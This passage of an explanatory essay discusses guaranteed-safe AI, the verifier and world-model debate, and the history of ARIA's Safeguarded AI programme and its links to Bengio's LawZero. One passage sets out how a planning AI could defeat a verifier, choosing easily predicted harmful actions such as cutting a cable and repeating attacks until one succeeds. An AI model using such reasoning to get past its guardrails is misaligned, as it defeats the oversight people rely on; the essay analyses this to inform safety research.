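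Dickson also says that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe, now at ARIA, pointed out in a comment that this is unfair to the 2024 paper, whose specifications can allow a stated probability of harm.

Ammann replies that a model has to be accurate but not exact. It can be true and useful to say that a machine will stay below 50 °C even if nobody can predict its exact temperature. A sound overapproximation is a model that allows for everything that could happen and some things that could not. For the vaccine box, engineers who know only that the air will be at most 35 °C can still prove that the vaccine has at least four hours.

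Ammann applies the idea to viruses. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the pair could let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, this means 90,000 calculations, each covering a tiny patch of cell membrane, which is far less work than simulating a body. She acknowledges that this check would also block some useful gene therapies, and that current methods cannot carry out the wider plan she builds on it.

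Her answer replaces Dickson's question with a narrower one. A sequence could damage crops instead of people, or encode a toxin, which does not have to enter cells as a virus does. Several viral proteins might also act together in a way that is not apparent from any pair. Each gap needs its own model, and somebody has to think of the gap first. So the objection fails for any particular well-defined hazard, but it still applies to the broad claim that a sequence is harmless.

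Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious reply. They observe that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can devise complicated plans and carry them out reliably. They reason that if an AI can do this, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models of the world.

A planner needs to know much less than a verifier, though. The AI needs only one plan that works, and it can choose one whose consequences are easy to predict, such as cutting a cable, over one that depends on people's moods. The verifier has to handle whichever action the AI proposes, just as a guard has to know about every window in a house even though a burglar needs only one unlocked.

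Reliability can also come from feedback and repetition. A driver crosses a city every day without being able to predict the traffic. An AI whose attacks each succeed 10% of the time has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, even if its model of the target is poor.

The argument is stronger if the verifier only has to assess the plan in front of it. If an AI can foresee the result of its plan, a guardrail of similar ability could in principle foresee it too. Bengio wants to build this kind of predictor. But the argument supports a system that estimates harm at run time more than one that supplies an auditable model, because the AI's knowledge may exist only in a network that nobody can read. The argument also doesn't cover accidental harm or the laboratory's result, where no planner has foreseen the outcome.

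Another difficulty is whether AI can help with modelling soon enough. Dickson expects it to help only once it has surpassed human experts, which he considers too late. Ammann expects useful help sooner, from assistants that suggest parts of a model and search for counterexamples while people keep control of it. She aims to cover only AI systems that are too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover new physics by thought alone. Her view seems more plausible for engineered systems, because a modelling assistant for supply chains does not have to outdo human experts. The biological cases, however, depend on scientific knowledge that nobody yet has.

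### Strict models for machines and weaker ones for people

Ammann does not expect guaranteed-safe methods to suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do. One commenter on her reply asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another commenter on the essay called useful overapproximations "risible" and thought that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The question about psychology is harder to answer, but the objection to monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

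Crowds are easier to model than individuals when people act independently. Suppose a grid supplies a million homes, each with a 2-kilowatt kettle that is on 1% of the time. If people use their kettles independently, the total demand is about 20 megawatts and rarely varies by more than half a megawatt. But if 10% of homes put the kettle on at half-time in a football final, the demand is 200 megawatts. Grid engineers know about football finals, but a lockdown is harder to anticipate. Dalrymple gives lockdowns as a reason for connecting models of different fields, so that a model of an epidemic can change the demand in a model of the grid. Scientist AI could look for shared causes that no specialist in either field has considered.

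Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to mix levels of world model. In the vaccine shipment, engineers would use a proven model of how the box warms, check every action open to a driver, and use learned probabilities for customs. If a driver might open the box, no controller can pass verification, but the company can seal the box and add a sensor that reports tampering. Engineers can often change a system until their model describes it well, which may be the greatest advantage of working on engineered systems.

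DNA synthesis suits the same division between proof and learned model. Dalrymple and colleagues think it feasible to build synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would cover the machine's hardware and software, while a learned model would help decide which sequences to forbid. If the list of forbidden sequences omits 5% of the dangerous ones, the machine will make them on request without violating its specification. Scientist AI could estimate the danger of each unlisted sequence and refer doubtful ones to a biologist, but protection against those sequences would then depend on the accuracy of its estimates.

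The laboratory could also turn part of its question into an engineering problem. It could keep the method on a server with verified access controls instead of publishing it, and approved researchers could submit a vaccine design and receive the finished material. The strict model would cover the server, and the weaker model would cover only the people with access. If 50 staff can see the method and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 5%. But the laboratory knows who these 50 people are, and it can lower the risk by giving fewer people access.

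## Joint work between the two research programmes, 2024 to 2026

The two programmes were much closer in 2024 than they are now. ARIA widened its plan to include methods like Bengio's, appointed him as an adviser and prepared to spend £18 million on a new UK organisation that could have developed them. It cancelled that organisation in late 2025, before choosing anyone to run it. ARIA now funds proofs about software, while LawZero is building a general predictor for questions that engineers have no equations for.

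### A common plan in 2024

ARIA published the first version of its programme thesis in February 2024. That month Bengio posted his outline of a cautious Scientist AI, in which he called Dalrymple "my collaborator". He pointed readers to the ARIA thesis for "the kind of approach we are both interested in", and wrote that he expected the UK government to fund it. He had also received funding for his own research but did not name the source.

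*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed in May. Dalrymple is the first of its seventeen authors and Bengio the third. The others include Ammann, who already worked on ARIA's programme; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who now leads one of the theory projects ARIA funds. The paper treats Bengio's proposal and ARIA's gatekeeper as part of the same family of approaches, and its scales for world models and verifiers gave the two programmes a common vocabulary.

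Dalrymple used those scales when he revised the thesis later in 2024. ARIA's programme had three technical areas: TA1 (tools for writing and checking models), TA2 (machine learning) and TA3 (applications). In the revision, Dalrymple gave TA2 four objectives and matched three of them to levels in the May paper.

| Objective of the original TA2 | Levels in the May 2024 paper | Where Bengio's methods could fit |
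|---|---|---|
| Help specialists write world models and specifications | World models, 2 to 4 | A learned distribution over models is at Level 2 |
| Reason consistently from a world model | Verifiers, 6 | Amortised inference |
| Verify that an action or plan is safe | Verifiers, 7 to 9 | Amortised inference with a search for worst cases (7) or a formula for its remaining error (8) |
| Train controllers that a verifier can approve | None given | A run-time check on each action |

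Dalrymple wrote that he added the estimation of conditional probabilities, which the first version lacked, to cover all the approaches he wanted TA2 to explore. He credited the changes to public feedback and discussions with experts, but did not name Bengio. Bengio was proposing this kind of estimation, so he seems likely to have influenced the change, though the thesis does not confirm it.

On 7 August 2024 ARIA appointed Bengio as the programme's Scientific Director. He was to advise the whole programme, particularly on TA2 and TA3, while Dalrymple continued to run it. ARIA wrote in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) that his research "aligns closely" with its search for a gatekeeper. It also made the announcement in its newsletter, where it appealed for people to help set up a non-profit organisation for TA2.

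The harm-bound paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also appeared that month. Dalrymple is not among its authors. Its mathematics was relevant to ARIA's third objective, and TA2 could have funded training a network to replace the paper's idealised oracle.

### The organisation ARIA planned

The original TA2 was to be a single research effort inside one organisation to build the gatekeeper's AI components and show that they could compete with ordinary AI. The organisation would keep a powerful AI system in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with guarantees, and only these narrower systems would leave.

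Dalrymple also had a strategic reason for the programme. Companies and governments might all prefer to use very capable AI only inside systems with guarantees, but each could lose by waiting alone. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he estimated that cooperation would become rational if the safe route took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He thought people currently expected it to take 30 years and produce 3%, and that a successful programme could shift those expectations to 13 years and 6%. All of these figures are his assumptions. Even a good demonstration on an electricity grid would not have shown that the same approach could work for much more general AI within 13 years.

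In its *Request for EOI TA2* (August 2024), ARIA invited expressions of interest and promised a first funding call later that year, but Dalrymple's call for proposals did not open until 2 April 2025. It offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people. The teams would spend three and a half months writing a full proposal and could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice to discuss it. ARIA would then choose one organisation to receive the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's £59 million.

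The second call opened on 25 June 2025 and was due to close on 1 October. Teams that had missed the first stage could still apply, and ARIA reserved the right not to fund any applicant. Work would start at the beginning of 2026 and finish with the programme at the end of 2027.

Governance mattered as much as machine learning in the selection. Dalrymple's second call allowed proposals up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Applicants had to explain how they would choose and replace board members, protect the organisation's non-profit status and stop its inventions from passing to somebody with other aims. They also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and did not let universities host the work directly, but either could set up a separate non-profit in the UK.

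These rules were meant to prevent misuse, because a method that reliably makes an AI system satisfy any specification would also work for a harmful one. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* therefore called for a secure environment that would prevent leaks of model weights and even of most concrete ideas for algorithms. ARIA expected the organisation to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets, whereas the tools from TA1 were to be open source.

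Secrecy would have been a bigger problem for learned posteriors than for proofs. A regulator can check a proof certificate without knowing how the AI that found it was trained. A learned posterior has no such certificate, so the regulator would need to examine the data, the training method and tests for missing modes. If the organisation had adopted Bengio's methods and kept the details secret, outsiders would have had little basis for trusting its estimates.

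The April 2025 call was technically closer to Bengio's guardrail than any other ARIA document. It described a world model that would be uncertain, so the system could estimate a bound on the probability of violating the specification and reject any action or plan whose bound exceeded a threshold. The call listed proof certificates as an alternative and left applicants to work out which method was more effective.

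ARIA expected a full definition of the modelling language in September 2026 and the finished software in August or September 2027. The TA2 organisation would have had only about four months to use the finished software before the programme ended, and the application teams were supposed to deliver working products in those same months. The organisation would have had to do most of its research with prototypes.

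### LawZero starts in Montréal

LawZero launched on 3 June 2025, between ARIA's two calls, with more than 15 researchers. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, which remains its operating partner. LawZero (2025) named five donors from its incubation phase: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. ARIA is not among them, and the announcement does not state the total funding.

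Press reports differ on LawZero's initial funding. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) gives $40 million from philanthropic backers. Be Giant is Canadian and does not specify the currency. At mid-2025 exchange rates, 40 million Canadian dollars were worth about 29 million US dollars, which could explain some of the difference. In pounds, the total would be about £22 million if the dollars were Canadian and £30 million if they were American.

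The planned UK organisation would have had at least £21.6 million, including the outside money that ARIA required, and would have been similar in size to LawZero. Both were non-profits for safe AI with Bengio's involvement. But LawZero could choose its own technical approach, whereas the UK organisation would have had to pursue ARIA's four objectives and connect its work to ARIA's tools.

ARIA required the recipient of the £18 million to be based in the UK, so LawZero could not have taken the money as a purely Canadian organisation. It could have founded a UK affiliate and applied through that, but no published document shows that it did, or that Bengio considered it. ARIA's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers would have required Bengio to withdraw from any decision about an application from LawZero.

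### Why ARIA dropped the original TA2

ARIA stopped the selection as the October deadline approached. It has not published the exact date, but it explained the decision on 28 November 2025 in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview with Dalrymple. He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not select any team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple soon agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

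His main reason was the pace of AI progress. For a year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded his expectations for the last four or five models. He now thought many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help, so a dedicated team was worth much less. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools in TA1, which the new models could use.

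This reasoning is convincing for proof search, because a proof checker can confirm a proof from any company's AI. Better general models can also help specialists write equations. But greater capability does not by itself remove the confident mistakes that Bengio attributes to ordinary training. When ARIA cancelled all of TA2, it also gave up the objective closest to Bengio's research.

Dalrymple did not say that amortised inference had failed or that he had lost confidence in Scientist AI. He hoped to demonstrate the tools on a formally verified firewall, which would protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. He also wanted to give the tools to AI companies for training models. A proof checker is useful for training because it requires a program to be correct in every case, whereas a model can pass a limited set of tests with a program that fails in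 other cases.

ARIA then reconsidered TA3, which had focused on physical systems such as electricity grids and medicine supply chains. TA3 was originally meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general chat service. ARIA explained that this plan had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had disproved the assumption. It dropped the second phase of the work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, which it considered more urgent, but let existing projects run to their planned end.

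Dalrymple also chose to step back from running the programme. He became Technical Advisor, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, became Programme Director. ARIA kept its contracts with the TA1 researchers unchanged.

In May 2026 the programme's new thesis reduced the three technical areas to two and reused the label TA2, which now has two meanings.

| | Original TA2 | Current TA2 |
|---|---|---|
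| Name | Machine Learning | Applications |
| Task | Build the AI components of the gatekeeper | Use AI-assisted proofs on important systems, starting with cybersecurity |
| Earlier number | TA2 | TA3 |
| Main funding | £18 million for one organisation, never awarded | £22 million for eight projects |
| Status | Cancelled in late 2025 | Active |

A call for the current TA2 opened on 20 May 2026. It has two tracks, one for "blue teams" that build software with proofs of its security and one for a "red team" that attacks the results. ARIA now invites further blue-team proposals on a rolling basis, according to its funding page. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner tests each verified system by attacking it, which helps check the threat models.

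### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann's thesis gives a second reason for the change. She thinks timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely, which undermines the strategic argument for the first version. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI, for instance by hardening software against attack. Its tools are still meant to work for physical systems later, including medical devices and energy networks.

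The new thesis does not mention Bengio, LawZero or Scientist AI, though its reading list includes the May 2024 paper that Bengio co-wrote. The plan still depends on world models, but AI agents and human specialists are to write them together in a formal language. Ammann still wants this language to express ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. She sets no objective for training a network to approximate the posterior over possible models.

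Ammann proposes using machine learning to produce neural certificates, in which a network learns a formula that a simple checker can test. For a grid controller, the certificate might be a learned function that shows the system always returns to a stable state. The certificate helps with the proof but not with the world model of the grid.

Ammann recognises that, as AI does more of the proving, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to understand. The tools are therefore meant to help auditors find unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Scientist AI could contribute to the audit by estimating how likely each assumption is to fail, though she does not propose this.

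One of Ammann's open questions, whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, bears directly on LawZero's work. The programme assumes that AI agents can speed up modelling and proving without anyone having to trust them blindly, but Ammann writes that the size of the benefit still depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. If leading models do not remain steerable, people will need another source of drafts and criticism. LawZero intends its Predictor to be honest enough for this work but has not yet demonstrated that it is.

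The two programmes could also work together on scientific modelling. The thesis suggests climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy as future subjects, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. For these subjects, Ammann considers having verification check that a model is consistent rather than prove it correct. A Bayesian system could then weigh several consistent models against the evidence. However, cybersecurity comes first, and the programme ends in December 2027. ARIA had committed all the TA1 money by May 2026, so any joint project would probably need new funding.

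### People and money in common

Bengio is the clearest personal link, but it is unclear whether he still has a role at ARIA. The April 2025 call names him as Scientific Director. ARIA's explanation of the change in November 2025, its announcement of the new Programme Director and the May 2026 thesis do not mention him. In late 2026 the team section of the programme page did not list him either, but it also omitted Ammann, who was running the programme, so Bengio's absence from it does not show that he had stepped down.

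There is no evidence of a direct grant from ARIA to LawZero. ARIA's list of 22 TA1 theory projects includes neither LawZero nor Mila. It does include Kosoy, whose work on credal sets offers an alternative to Bengio's posteriors, and Abate, who co-authored the May 2024 paper. ARIA has confirmed that it funded a handful of teams to prepare proposals for the original TA2, but it has not named them on its public pages, so LawZero or Mila could have received a small grant at that stage.

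The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, indirectly links the two programmes. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported an initial £15 million and listed ARIA among the partners. Speaking for ARIA in the UK government's press release, Ammann expressed particular interest in collaborating on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI. The fund has since grown to more than £27 million, and UK AISI still lists ARIA as a backer.

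According to UK AISI, LawZero's Scientist AI is one of the 60 projects that the Alignment Project chose to fund from more than 800 applications. ARIA is one of the fund's backers, which links it to LawZero, but no published figure shows how much LawZero received or whether any of it came from ARIA. Several other backers could have paid for it, including Schmidt Sciences, which was also one of LawZero's first donors.

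Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so his seat does not mean that he had a say in LawZero's award. It is unclear how the fund handled the possible conflict of interest.

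The subjects of the two programmes also overlapped in a stream on provably safe AI at MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Students were to investigate whether current AI could help write a detailed formal model of the world, or produce agents with proof certificates for small demonstrations. These questions are close to ARIA's original plan, but most of the mentors came from Bengio's circle. MATS's *Provably safe AI* lists Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Samuel Buteau of Mila, and Matt MacDermott, a doctoral student at Imperial College London who was working on cautious Scientist AI as an intern at Mila.

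The fourth of Bengio's fellow mentors, Jason Gross, works on proofs about neural networks. One project he suggested was to study a small network that finds the largest number in a list and look for a short proof of how well it performs. The aim was to learn how proofs could handle the many small, apparently unimportant numbers inside a trained network. This work is closer to formal verification than to Bayesian inference, so students in this stream could have learned from both traditions. The page is undated and contains no results.

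Dalrymple is not among the mentors. Ammann also mentors at MATS, but in a separate stream on founding organisations and building research fields, according to MATS's *Nora Ammann*.

ARIA had planned more formal collaboration with researchers abroad. The revised 2024 thesis proposed joint workshops, long research visits and shared working groups, especially with countries whose researchers do not need special UK security clearance for sensitive subjects. Canada is one of these countries. A later request for expressions of interest added joint funding calls, and ARIA expected the original TA2 organisation to share safety-critical information with foreign counterparts. LawZero would have been an obvious partner, but ARIA cancelled the TA2 organisation four months after LawZero's launch, and neither ARIA nor LawZero has published an agreement to work together.
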